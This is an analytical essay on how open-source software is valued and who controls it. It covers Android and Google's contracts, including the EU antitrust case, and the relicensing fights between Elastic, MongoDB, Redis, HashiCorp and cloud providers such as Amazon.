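Free software is hard to value because national accounts record what people pay. A free program adds nothing directly to gross domestic product, however many companies depend on it. *Digital Dark matter*, a set of slides by the economist Shane Greenstein, uses the term "digital dark matter" for assets that have no apparent price, can be copied without limit and help produce other things.

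Free copies of Apache left no sales record, unlike the Mosaic browser, which the University of Illinois licensed for millions of dollars. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*, Greenstein and Nagle (2014) report this contrast and estimate Apache's value from a 1 per cent sample of publicly accessible web servers in the United States. They estimated that Apache would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion if it were priced like comparable commercial software, equal to 1.3 to 8.7 per cent of the country's recorded stock of packaged software. Even the lower figure is large for a single program that official statistics left out.

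Leaving out Apache also distorts other measurements. If a company sells more because it has good free server software, economists may credit its staff or machines instead. In *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein tracked the use of free server software over a long period and found that updates to it can distort the results of studies of why firms become more productive.

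*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates the value of widely used open-source software as a whole. According to the forum post *Papers We Love (FOSS Edition)*, its estimates are $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side. The supply-side value is the cost of writing all the software again once. The demand-side value, about 2,100 times as large, is roughly what it would cost if every company that uses a program had to write its own replacement. For example, if a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, its supply-side value is $1 million and its demand-side value is $2 billion.

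If companies lost open-source software, a few sellers would write each program and license it to the others, instead of thousands of companies each writing their own. The $8.8 trillion therefore measures avoided duplication, not money that businesses would otherwise spend. Nagle's own summary was that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, reproduces that claim but considers the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. A study for the European Commission estimated a different quantity, open source's contribution to the European Union's GDP, at €65 billion to €95 billion, according to Tidelift, which sells services for open-source software.

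Even a perfect estimate of this kind would reveal little about who holds power. The value Greenstein and Nagle calculated depends on how many servers run Apache, and it would be the same whether 1,000 publishers owned one server each or one company owned all 1,000. Large companies may also benefit more than small ones. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found measurable productivity gains from free software only in firms with other capabilities that complemented it.

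### Early warnings about data and services

In the early 2000s, supporters of free software had good reason to expect it to displace closed programs. "Instead, Software as a Service (SaaS) happened," as Praxagora's *Drawing from the library stacks* puts it. A few people in the movement saw early that companies could use open code to build services that customers did not control.

O'Reilly liked to ask audiences how many of them used Linux and then how many used Google. Everyone who used Google was using Linux, he explained in a 2004 talk summarised in *OSBC2004* (2004). Copyleft did not apply to programs that Google ran only as a service, but O'Reilly argued that most programmers would have had little use for Google's code even if they had received it, because the value was in the data and the dealings with customers. He had said in 2003 that lock-in on the internet would depend on data rather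 than closed software, according to eWeek's *OReilly Gazes Into the Future of Open Source*. The following year he told an open-source conference that free and open software did not guarantee freedom in such markets, Galli (2004) reported in *OReilly*.

O'Reilly correctly predicted where the largest web companies would get their strength before most of them had reached their full size. His more specific forecasts were less reliable. In 2003 he predicted that eBay would someday buy the database maker Oracle, which it never did. He also expected the growth of private databases to provoke a "Free Data movement" within ten years, much as closed software had provoked the free-software movement. Wikipedia, which he saw as an early sign of this, became very successful, but no movement produced a free substitute for Google's search records or Amazon's customer reviews. He also underestimated software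 interfaces as a means of control. They gave companies little control on the open web, but companies later gained new interfaces of their own through mobile phones and cloud services.

Stallman cared more about who controls a person's computing than about markets. In a 2010 essay for Boston Review, he argued that an online service could be worse for its users than a closed program, because they do not even have a copy of the executable file. They must also hand over their data, and the operator can change the program at any time. Many of his allies hoped that free server software would solve the problem, but Stallman replied that it would give freedom only to the server's operator.

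He was right about this. In the later version of his essay, *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he adds that operators can exploit lock-in through many small price rises.

Stallman's definition of the problem left out much of the power that web companies were gaining. He counts an activity as a person's own computing, which they should control, if they could do it without contacting anyone else, given all the necessary free software and data and computers of any size. Editing a photograph passes this test, but buying from a shop does not, because the shop has to take part. He also exempts web search, because users are looking through other people's data, and the basic functions of social networks, because they are for communication. These exemptions make sense if the question is who should control a calculation, but they cover the main businesses of Amazon, Google and Facebook.

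The test also assumes unlimited computers, which most people and companies lack. Stallman had no objection to renting a server if the customer chose the software on it. In a message to a mailing list, Stallman (2013) called such rental and software as a service "as different as can be". The distinction is sound for control over the software, but the company that owns the machines still sets the rental price and decides how much capacity to offer. By 2013, Amazon had built a large business renting out machines.

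Moglen argued in his 2010 speech that the internet's designers had meant it to be a network of equals, but the industry had put powerful servers in the middle and weak personal computers at the edge. Servers keep logs of what people do on them. When a few companies own the servers, they also own the logs and can infer things that users never chose to reveal. Moglen admitted that free software had helped make this possible, because those companies ran on it.

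Moglen thought search had to be centralized, at least for the time being, but saw no technical reason why social networking did. He proposed a personal web server no bigger than a phone charger. It would run free software, collect its owner's material from social networks and store encrypted backups on friends' machines. Suitable hardware already cost $99, and he expected the price to fall to $29.99 if millions of people bought it. The owner would keep the logs, and the police would need a search warrant to see them. He expected the server to be so successful that Facebook would go bankrupt.

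Facebook instead sold shares to the public in 2012 and grew to billions of users. Moglen was right about what Facebook held that its users did not, and right that small personal servers were technically possible, but he mistakenly treated the problem as one of engineering. He said that once programmers had made one good copy of the software, they would have all the copies they needed. That was true, but people used Facebook because their friends were there. Someone who bought a personal server would have had to persuade those friends to move too, and then keep the machine working, while Facebook was free and needed no maintenance.

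## Android and Google's control of an open operating system

Mobile phones gave companies a better opportunity for lock-in than the open web had, because the company behind a phone's operating system can influence which apps run on it and which come preinstalled. Google has this influence over Android, even though it publishes the code for anyone to copy.

In 2005 Google bought the company that first developed Android. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), Google saw that people were starting to use the internet on phones and wanted them to keep using its search engine there, because search advertising brought in most of its revenue. By 2018 Android ran on about 80 per cent of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide.

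### The open code and the closed apps

An ordinary Android phone combines open and closed software. The open part, the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), provides the basic functions of an operating system on top of the Linux kernel. Google publishes the source code of each new version, mostly under a permissive licence, and anyone can fork it. The closed part is Google Mobile Services (GMS), a bundle that includes the Play Store, Google Search, Chrome and Maps. A manufacturer can put AOSP on its phones without asking Google, but it needs a contract to add GMS.

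GMS also includes application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands through which an app uses functions that other software provides. A taxi app, for example, can use Google's APIs to find the passenger, draw a map and send an alert when the car arrives. Those commands fail on a phone with only the open code, so the programmer has to rewrite parts of the app to use another supplier's services.

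The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) records that Google did not dispute that the gap between its own APIs and the open code widened throughout 2011 to 2018. A company could therefore copy all of AOSP and still end up with a phone that ran many popular apps badly. The phone would also lack the Play Store, which supplied more than 90 per cent of apps downloaded on Android devices outside China. Manufacturers told the Commission that they needed the store, partly because phone owners could not lawfully download it themselves.

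### How the contracts worked

A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to accept a distribution agreement that also required it to install Google Search and, from August 2012, Chrome. The manufacturer could add a rival's search app or browser but could not leave out Google's.

Before it could get the distribution agreement, the manufacturer had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement. This required every Android-based device it sold, including those without Google apps, to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass a series of tests. A company that sold ten million phones a year and tried an incompatible fork on 100,000 of them would have risked losing the Play Store on the other 9.9 million.

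Google also offered many manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue. Until March 2014, some of these agreements barred the partner from installing a rival search app on any device in an agreed range. If Google paid $2 a phone on ten million phones, a manufacturer that put a rival's app on one million of them would lose $20 million, and the rival would have to offer $20 a phone to cover the loss. Google gradually replaced these contracts with ones that applied to each device separately. Installing a rival's app on one device then no longer lost the partner its payments on the others, but Google still paid for exclusivity on the devices covered.

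The contracts reinforced one another. The distribution agreement allowed rival search apps, but between 2011 and 2016 revenue-sharing agreements excluded them from more than half of the Android devices with Google's apps sold in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries).

### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission in 2013. In July 2018 the Commission found that all three kinds of contract were illegal, fined Google €4.34 billion and gave it 90 days to stop. The Commission said it was not questioning the open-source model or Android itself.

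The Commission assessed Google's dominance in the market for operating systems that phone manufacturers could license. Android had more than 95 per cent of that market outside China. Apple's iOS did not count, because Apple does not license it to other companies. The Commission considered whether Apple indirectly restrained Google, since manufacturers might lose customers to the iPhone if Android got worse. It concluded that the restraint was too weak. iPhones usually cost more, people who switched could lose their apps and data, and Google would lose little search revenue because its search engine was also the default on Apple's devices.

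The Commission then had to show that pre-installing an app mattered even though users could quickly download another. It pointed out that in 2016 more than 95 per cent of searches went through Google on phones with Google Search and Chrome pre-installed, compared with less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pre-installation, because people who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than other people did.

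Google appealed to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. In September 2022 the court upheld the Commission's findings on bundled apps and forks but rejected its finding on revenue sharing across a whole range of devices (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision*, 2022). The judges found errors in the Commission's test of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Google's payments, including its estimates of the rival's costs and of the searches the rival could win. The Commission had also wrongly refused Google a hearing on that test. The court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

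The case ended on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). One of Google's arguments was that the Commission should have examined what would have happened without the anti-fragmentation agreements. Google said it would still have reserved its APIs for compatible phones, and that manufacturers would have avoided incompatible forks for that reason alone. The court held that the Commission could prove harm by other means and did not need such a comparison. The judgment settles that Google broke the law, but it leaves open how well a fork would have done under fairer contracts.

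Later events in Europe lend some support to Google's argument. From October 2018, Google let manufacturers there sell phones running incompatible forks alongside phones with Google's apps, and it offered the Play Store separately from Search and Chrome for a fee. No fork has since become a major competitor on European phones. But Android had been gaining users and apps for years by then, so the lack of a major fork since 2018 is weak evidence of what forks could have achieved in 2011.

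### Google's case for compatibility

Google's main defence was that the rules prevented fragmentation, the spread of Android versions that could not run the same apps. Compatibility lets developers write an app once for phones from many manufacturers and lets buyers change brands without losing their apps. Desktop Linux had suffered from the lack of it. Google complained that the General Court had cited Android's rapid growth as evidence that fragmentation did not threaten Android, without asking whether the rules had made that growth possible.

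HMD, which made Nokia-branded phones, and Gigaset, a German phone manufacturer, supported Google in court. Small manufacturers have good reason to value compatibility, because few developers would adapt an app just for them.

The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on phones with its own apps, but objected to its ban on manufacturers also selling incompatible phones. A manufacturer could have sold one model that passed Google's tests and another that ran a fork, and the first would have run Android apps as well as before. Google replied that a bad fork could damage the reputation of Android as a whole. The judges thought Google could have dealt with this by reserving the Android name for approved devices, and found that it had given no detailed evidence that this would fail. Google's defence therefore justifies the compatibility tests much better than the ban.

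Google also argued that Android had created "more choice for everyone, not less", as quoted in SCL's *Google Fine for Android Dominance Actions*. Compared with a market led by Apple, this is right. Manufacturers that could not have afforded to develop an operating system got one without a licence fee, and they sold phones at prices well below Apple's. They competed hard on screens, cameras and cost, but could not easily offer a different set of basic services. Google made the operating system cheap as a complement to search, from which it earned its money.

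### Amazon's fork

Amazon is the best-known company to have left Google's version of Android by choice. It built Fire OS from Android's open-source code, replaced the Play Store with its own app store and launched the Kindle Fire tablet in November 2011. It cost $199, compared with $499 for Apple's cheapest iPad. The research firm IDC estimated that Amazon shipped 4.7 million in the last quarter of that year, about 17 per cent of tablets shipped worldwide.

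Amazon could do this because, unlike most manufacturers, it already sold books, films and music and had a popular website on which to advertise the tablet. It could accept a small profit on the device and earn more from what people bought on it. People who mainly want to read and watch films on a tablet also need fewer apps than people choosing a phone.

Amazon's Fire Phone, released in 2014, sold poorly. It was expensive at first and lacked Google's apps and many others that people expected. Amazon took a $170 million charge, largely for unsold phones and supplier commitments, and stopped selling the phone in 2015.

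Google's contracts also stopped Amazon from getting Fire OS onto other companies' devices. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to make devices that ran it, saying this would clearly breach their anti-fragmentation agreements, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Amazon had to build and sell all the hardware itself, and app developers had fewer users to gain by supporting the system. Google blamed the failure of Fire OS on other causes, including its lack of the Play Store. The General Court accepted that there might be other reasons but noted that they also depended partly on Google's commercial policy.

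In 2012 Acer cancelled the launch of a phone with Aliyun OS, an operating system from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, after Google objected that the system was an incompatible version of Android. Alibaba denied that Aliyun was a version of Android at all.

### Huawei after 2019

Huawei lost access to GMS for new phones in May 2019, when the US government put the Chinese company on a list of businesses that American firms, including Google, may not supply without a licence. But American export rules generally do not cover source code that anyone can download, so Huawei could keep using AOSP. That autumn it launched its Mate 30 phone with Android's open code and none of Google's apps.

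Buyers in China hardly noticed the loss of Google's services, because the main ones were already unavailable there and Chinese companies ran their own app stores. Huawei's sales collapsed in Europe, where people expected Google Maps, YouTube and the Play Store. The company promised $1 billion to attract developers to its own services, but could not quickly replace Google's.

Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, 189 million in 2020 and only about 35 million in 2021. The loss of Google's apps explains only part of the decline. In 2020 the United States also cut Huawei off from the factories that made its most advanced chips. That November, Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor, whose phones were then no longer counted in Huawei's figures.

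Huawei meanwhile developed HarmonyOS. The versions it put on phones from 2021 still contained Android code and ran Android apps, so owners could upgrade without losing their apps. In late 2024 Huawei released a version without that code, so developers had to write new apps for it. By then HarmonyOS had a large enough share of the Chinese market to persuade them to do so. Counterpoint, a research firm, put HarmonyOS at 17 per cent of Chinese smartphone sales in the first quarter of 2024, one point ahead of Apple's iOS.

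Android's open licence gave Huawei about five years to build a replacement while it kept selling phones. Without AOSP, it would have needed a finished operating system and a full set of apps almost at once. But few other companies could have used that time so effectively. Huawei had thousands of engineers, government support and a huge home market in which Google's services did not matter.

### Epic's case over the Play Store

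In 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to its game Fortnite to avoid Google's commission of up to 30 per cent. Google removed Fortnite from the Play Store, and Epic sued. In December 2023 an American jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the market for payments inside them.

Judge James Donato's order of October 2024 went further than the European decision to help rivals get started. For three years, Google would have to carry competing app stores inside the Play Store in the United States and let them offer the Play Store's apps, except those whose developers objected. Google also would not be allowed to force developers to use its payment system or pay manufacturers to favour its store. Access to the catalogue directly addressed a network effect, because a new store would otherwise have had few apps to attract users.

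An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend it that October. In November 2025 Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would replace some of these duties. Google would make approved rival stores easy to install from the web instead of carrying them itself, and it would lower its commissions. The change would apply worldwide, but rival stores would have to find their own apps.

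Epic had mostly lost a similar case against Apple in 2021, although iPhones were more closed than Android phones at the time. Part of the reason is that Apple makes its own phones and needs no contracts with other manufacturers. Google had given manufacturers an open system and then used agreements and payments to limit what they did with it, which gave Epic's lawyers evidence.

### Closed development and registered developers

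Google used to develop some parts of Android in public, where outsiders could follow each change. In March 2025 it moved this work to its internal systems, saying this would simplify development. It still publishes finished versions, and planned to do so twice a year from 2026. The code is as free to copy as before, but a company that maintains a fork sees changes later and has less chance to influence them. Manufacturers with a Google contract can see the work in progress.

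In a more disputed change, Google announced in August 2025 that developers would have to register with it even if they never used the Play Store. Developers must prove their identity, then register each app's package name (the unique label a phone uses to recognise it) and signing key (a cryptographic code that proves who issued it). Google's *Android developer verification* explains that the rule covers apps from any source on certified devices, which are those Google has approved to carry its own apps. The rule therefore doesn't apply to phones running an independent fork, but those phones don't have GMS.

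The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, at first only for seven app stores, including Google's and Samsung's. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will extend to those stores in every country from January 2027 and to all other install sources over the following months.

Google's reason is security. Its blog post *Android developer verification* reports that the company found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside an official store, than on Google Play. Criminals often persuade victims over the phone to install a fake banking app, and requiring a verified identity makes it harder for these criminals to return under a new name. But the malware figure combines every source outside the Play Store, from links in scam messages to carefully run app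 collections, so it does not show that any particular alternative is dangerous.

One of those alternatives is F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps. Its team inspects an app's source code for advertisements and trackers, then compiles the app itself so that users can trust it to match the published code. F-Droid usually signs the result with its own key. This arrangement is hard to fit into Google's scheme because F-Droid cannot make thousands of independent developers register, and registering the package names itself would in effect take exclusive distribution rights from them. F-Droid pointed out that Google already scans certified phones for malware through Play Protect, and argued that the plan's real purpose was to tighten control. It warned that the plan would "end the F-Droid project", Android Authority reported.

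Google then softened the plan so that experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what it calls an advanced flow. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), the user must turn on a setting meant for developers, confirm their identity, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay is meant to interrupt scammers who pressure people to act at once. People who install apps from a computer using ADB, a developer tool, do not have to wait. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

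These exceptions make F-Droid's prediction look too pessimistic. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid was still running in September 2026 and preparing a completely rewritten app. The Keep Android Open campaign has also overstated the update's effect by claiming that it will irrevocably block people from running the software they choose. Still, many ordinary users will give up when faced with a warning and a day's wait, and developers who want to avoid losing them have to accept Google's terms. Google says registered apps already account for over 99 per cent of installations, which suggests that most people will notice little. It also means that Google could make distribution harder for the remaining developers without annoying many customers.

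### What open code changed

Phone manufacturers would probably have had a cheap alternative to Apple even if Google had kept Android's code closed. Google earned its money from search, so it had good reason to give the system away anyway. Low prices are therefore due more to Google's business model than to the open licence. If Android had not existed, manufacturers might have relied on Microsoft's phone system, which carried a licence fee, or on Nokia's Symbian, which was poorly suited to touchscreens.

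The licence mattered most to companies that wanted to leave Google's version of Android. Without AOSP, Amazon could not have launched a tablet so quickly, and Huawei could not have stayed in the phone business so easily after 2019. But both had to supply their own app store and services, and neither found a large market in Europe or America for phones without Google's. The right to fork Android was of little use to a smaller manufacturer unless somebody else had already built the services to go with it.

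## Database makers against cloud providers

Google could publish Android's code and keep most of its control because it also owned the Play Store and other services that phone manufacturers wanted. Companies that develop open-source databases usually own far less besides the code. Since 2018 several have dropped their open-source licences, complaining that cloud providers were building businesses on software the database companies had paid to develop.

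A database maker typically gives its program away and earns money from support, extra features or a managed service. A cloud provider can download the same program and sell its own managed service. The provider's customers already rent machines from it, so they can add a database in a few minutes and pay for it on their existing bill. The maker has to win each customer separately, and often has to rent machines from the provider it competes with.

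Suppose a database's maker and a cloud provider each spend $60 a month to run the database for one customer, and the maker spends another $20 per customer on programmers who improve it. The maker loses money at any price below $80. A provider that leaves the programming to the maker can charge $75 and keep $15. The maker's disadvantage shrinks if the provider also pays people to work on the code, so the two sides have argued bitterly about who contributes.

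Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, describes how investors who worry that a software maker is earning too little can press it to adopt a licence that hinders competitors. Users and rivals who dislike the new licence may then fork the last open version. About 18 projects moved from open-source licences to more restrictive ones between 2018 and 2024. A company can change the licence this way if it holds the necessary rights to everyone's contributions.

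### How Amazon came to sell Elasticsearch

Shay Banon published Elasticsearch in 2010 and helped found the company Elastic in 2012 to develop it. Elasticsearch finds documents that match a query, even in very large collections. Businesses use it to search websites and logs, which are records of computer activity. Banon built it on Lucene, an open-source search library, and released it under a permissive Apache licence.

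Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began selling a managed version of Elasticsearch in 2015. The licence allowed this, but Elastic objected to the name, Amazon Elasticsearch Service. In Elastic's *Amazon*, Banon complained that Amazon's chief technology officer had wrongly announced the service as a collaboration, and that customers still believed this years later. Elastic sued over its trademark, and the companies settled in February 2022.

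Elastic also tried to keep some features out of Amazon's service. In 2018 it published the source code of its paid features under its own Elastic License, which is not an open-source licence, and put those features in the same download as the free ones. It promised never to change the licence of the code already open. In 2019 AWS released a fully open-source package called Open Distro for Elasticsearch, which included encryption and access controls. Elastic said this package contained code a third party had copied from its commercial features.

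In January 2021 Elastic broke its promise, announcing in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that from version 7.11 users of the formerly open code would have to choose between the Elastic License and another restrictive licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Its stated aim was to stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service without contributing to it. Elastic expected few others to notice, because more than 90 per cent of new downloads were already under the Elastic License.

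### What the SSPL requires

MongoDB, which makes a database of the same name, wrote the SSPL in 2018. The database had previously been under the AGPL, which requires only people who modify a program to share source code, and only that of the program itself. Under the SSPL, a company that offers the program to others as a service must publish the source code of everything it uses to provide that service, even if it has not modified the program. The licence text, quoted in *OSS* by the analyst firm RedMonk, lists software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, among other things. The published code must allow a user to run the same service.

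Under the SSPL, Amazon might have had to publish much of the software that runs its cloud. A smaller provider that licensed its backup program from another company might not have had the right to publish it. RedMonk considers the terms nearly impossible to meet in practice. The law firm Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024) explains that the SSPL allows companies to sell a service, but the burden is heavy enough that most would probably buy a commercial licence instead. MongoDB owns the copyright to its program and doesn't need the SSPL's permission to run it, so it can sell a managed service without publishing the tools behind it.

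MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the Server Side Public License (SSPL), then withdrew the request when approval looked unlikely. In *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the Initiative objects that the SSPL takes away the right to use a program for any purpose, and cites Elastic's statement that its licence change would restrict cloud providers. RedMonk points to another of the Initiative's criteria, which bars a licence from restricting other software distributed with the program.

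A defender of the SSPL could reply that, much like copyleft, it puts a condition on a use without banning it, and that a provider does not distribute its hosting tools to anyone. These points are reasonable as arguments about the wording of the criteria but less convincing about the licence's purpose, since MongoDB and Elastic would have gained little from a condition that cloud providers could easily meet.

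### The OpenSearch fork

AWS responded within about a week, announcing in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it would fork version 7.10, the last under the Apache licence. The fork appeared in April 2021 as OpenSearch, and Amazon later renamed its service to match. AWS promised customers that they would not have to change their own programs. Because the fork began as a copy, moving to it required much less rewriting than moving to an unrelated search engine.

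That advantage has probably faded as the programs have developed separately. Bianca Lewis, who heads the foundation behind OpenSearch, told Prakash (2026) in *OpenSearch Is Done Being Called "the Elasticsearch Fork"* that the two are completely independent. A customer can still use either for many of the same jobs, but software written for the latest version of one may not work with the other.

AWS denied that it had taken without giving back. It listed nine changes to Elasticsearch that it had offered Elastic while building Open Distro, and said it had made more than 230 contributions to Lucene in 2020 alone. Elastic also relied on Lucene, so it benefited from that work.

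Foster measured contributions to Elasticsearch itself by counting commits, the separate changes programmers submit. In the year before the new licence took effect, Elastic's employees wrote 96 per cent of the lines added. Only three outsiders made ten or more commits, and together they wrote less than 1 per cent. These figures support Elastic's claim that it paid for nearly all the work on its program. They do not show whether outsiders offered little or whether Elastic, which decided what to accept, gave them little reason to try.

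At first, OpenSearch depended on Amazon almost as heavily. In its first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80 per cent of the added lines. In the year to September 2024, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 63 per cent, and six regular contributors from outside Amazon wrote 11 per cent. Most of the rest came from people who made only a few changes each.

Amazon then transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. An AWS executive told SiliconANGLE (2024) that some businesses were reluctant to invest heavily in open-source projects controlled by a single vendor. ETCentric's *AWS Transfers OpenSearch Stewardship to Linux Foundation* reports that Amazon continued to sell its managed OpenSearch service on the same terms.

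Control of OpenSearch is now divided between the board of the OpenSearch Software Foundation, which manages the money, and a technical committee, which oversees what goes into the code. Any company that pays $150,000 a year can appoint a board member. AWS, IBM, SAP and Uber are members at that level, and an AWS director was chairing the board in 2025. Freedain, Schnitter and colleagues (2026) report in *Driving open governance* that the technical committee has extended voting rights to all active maintainers, the people who review and approve changes. Amazon can no longer change the project's direction or licence by itself. It would still have great influence if its employees continued to write most of the code, because other members would have to replace those employees if Amazon withdrew.

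In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option, which made Elasticsearch's code open source again. Banon wrote that Elastic had known its earlier licence change would lead to a fork, and that the change had "worked" because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and the confusion over names had mostly gone. The change did succeed by that standard, but Elastic had also complained in 2021 that Amazon's service diverted money from its development work, and Amazon went on selling a very similar service. Lewis points out that Elastic still charges for advanced features, whereas all of OpenSearch is free.

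### MongoDB and Amazon DocumentDB

MongoDB changed its licence in 2018, and no fork followed. About three months later, in January 2019, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a closed managed database that accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB but contains none of its code, so customers could move some programs to it without rewriting them completely.

RedMonk rejects the view, held by some people outside MongoDB, that DocumentDB proved the company had needed the SSPL. It argues that Amazon could not have designed, built and tested a database in the short time between the switch to the SSPL and DocumentDB's release. Amazon must have started while MongoDB was still under the AGPL, which was apparently enough to keep it from using the code. No copyright licence on the code could have prevented DocumentDB, since Amazon copied the way programs communicate with MongoDB rather than its code.

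Imitating a popular database in this way takes a lot of money and many engineers, and Amazon had both. A small hosting company that wanted to keep offering MongoDB could use the last AGPL version, which would gradually become outdated, or negotiate with MongoDB.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis keeps data in working memory, where programs can reach it much faster than on a disk. Websites often use it for information they need constantly, such as who is logged in. The company behind it, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that the program would always keep its permissive licence. But in March 2024 the company moved new versions to a choice of the SSPL or a restrictive licence of its own, saying cloud providers were profiting from the program while it struggled to fund development.

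The charge that outsiders gave nothing back fits Redis poorly. In the year before the licence change, twelve regular contributors from other companies, including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, made 54 per cent of the commits, while six Redis employees made 28 per cent. Redis employees wrote 80 per cent of the added lines, though a few very large changes inflated that figure. In the six months after the licence change, none of the outsiders made five or more commits.

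Many of them had moved to Valkey, a fork that the Linux Foundation launched eight days after Redis changed its licence. In Valkey's first year, 52 people at 13 companies made at least five commits each, and 22 of them had worked on Redis before, according to *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026). Valkey therefore began with experienced maintainers, which OpenSearch had largely lacked. No company owns Valkey, but Amazon had the most people working on it in the first six months, and the main contributors also included staff from Google, Huawei and Tencent. Most of these companies sell cloud services.

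Redis added the AGPL as a license option in May 2025. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the program, explained that software developers had not accepted the SSPL. He did not mention Valkey, but RedMonk finds it implausible that the fork played no part in the decision.

### HashiCorp and OpenTofu

HashiCorp's dispute was mainly with smaller companies and concerned Terraform, an infrastructure tool rather than a database. Engineers write down which machines, networks and databases they want, and Terraform then creates them through a cloud provider. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform from an open-source licence to the Business Source License (BSL).

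The BSL lets people read, change and redistribute the code, but restricts its use in production (real work rather than testing). The licensor can relax this restriction, and HashiCorp allows production use unless someone offers the software to others in competition with HashiCorp's own products. Because the licence excludes a type of business use, it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Each version becomes open source after a set period of at most four years. Terraform 1.6, the first stable version under the BSL, came out in October 2023 and should become open source in October 2027, so a competitor that waits for the open version will get four-year-old software.

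More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto that asked HashiCorp to reverse its decision. When it refused, some of them forked Terraform under the Linux Foundation as OpenTofu. In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people at 11 organisations contributed regularly, and none of them had worked on Terraform before. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr wrote about 80 per cent of the added lines. All three companies sell services for managing Terraform projects, so they compete with HashiCorp, which IBM has since bought.

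OpenTofu shows that smaller companies can sustain a fork when their businesses depend on it and they share the work. It probably helped that OpenTofu runs on an engineer's own computer and sends instructions to somebody else's cloud, so its maintainers did not have to build data centres to offer a useful alternative.

### Revenue, contributors and users

There is only weak evidence that switching to restrictive licences made companies richer. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared the accounts of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp before and after their licence changes. Revenue kept growing at all three, but not meaningfully faster than before. After the changes, MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the three was profitable at the time.

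Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and many other factors affected their results. Growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger, so a steady rate could hide some benefit from the new licence. RedMonk acknowledges that nobody can observe what would have happened without the licence change. Elastic, at least, has survived competition with an open fork. Its quarterly revenue reached $478.1 million in mid-2026, up 15.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Elastic's (NYSE:ESTC) Q2 CY2026* (2026).

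It is even harder to say how much money the cloud providers took from the database makers. Amazon does not publish separate revenue figures for its search and database services. Some customers who chose Amazon would have bought from Elastic if Amazon had offered nothing similar, but others would have run the free program themselves.

Licence changes have not usually driven away a project's programmers. In *Before and After the Switch*, Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026) studied MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's charting program Kibana and a fourth project, Schema Registry, in the year before and the year after each change. Activity mostly stayed level or fell modestly. The companies' own employees made most of the commits throughout, and the most active outsiders did not leave en masse. Redis, which was not in the sample, differed because its outside contributors did much of the work and had employers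 willing to pay them to continue it elsewhere. Elasticsearch and Terraform had few outside contributors to lose.

Nobody has a reliable count of the forks' users. As a rough substitute, Foster used the numbers of stars (public bookmarks) and copies on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both the original programs and the forks remained in use, but the originals appeared to lose some users, especially to Valkey and OpenTofu. Download counts are less informative, because automated systems can fetch the same program repeatedly. Lewis gave OpenSearch's total downloads as 1.7 billion in August 2026, while LeMagIT's *OpenSearch, ce fork d'Elasticsearch que la Linux Foundation met en avant* (2026) put them at more than 2.4 billion that October. Such a large difference within three months suggests that the two figures count different things.

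### Who broke faith, and who could afford to fork

The database makers mainly argue that if companies cannot earn enough from the software they write, they will write less of it, and cloud providers will eventually have less to sell. Elastic argued that Amazon's service took money that would otherwise have paid for improvements. This was legal, but Elastic thought Amazon had ignored the open-source custom that companies profiting from a project should help maintain it.

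Critics replied that users had adopted Elasticsearch and Redis partly because the licences were permissive. Both companies had promised in writing not to change the licences. The Open Source Initiative added that volunteers had given Elastic their work for the common good and then found it in a proprietary product. AWS argued that Elastic simply wanted to keep competitors out to build a bigger business.

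Both complaints were about conduct that a permissive licence plainly allows. The licence let Amazon sell Elasticsearch without contributing and let Elastic put volunteers' code into a closed product. Elastic's written promise makes its conduct harder to defend, because users could reasonably have relied on that promise when they chose Elasticsearch. But the database makers were right that open-source licences leave development costs to whoever is willing to pay them.

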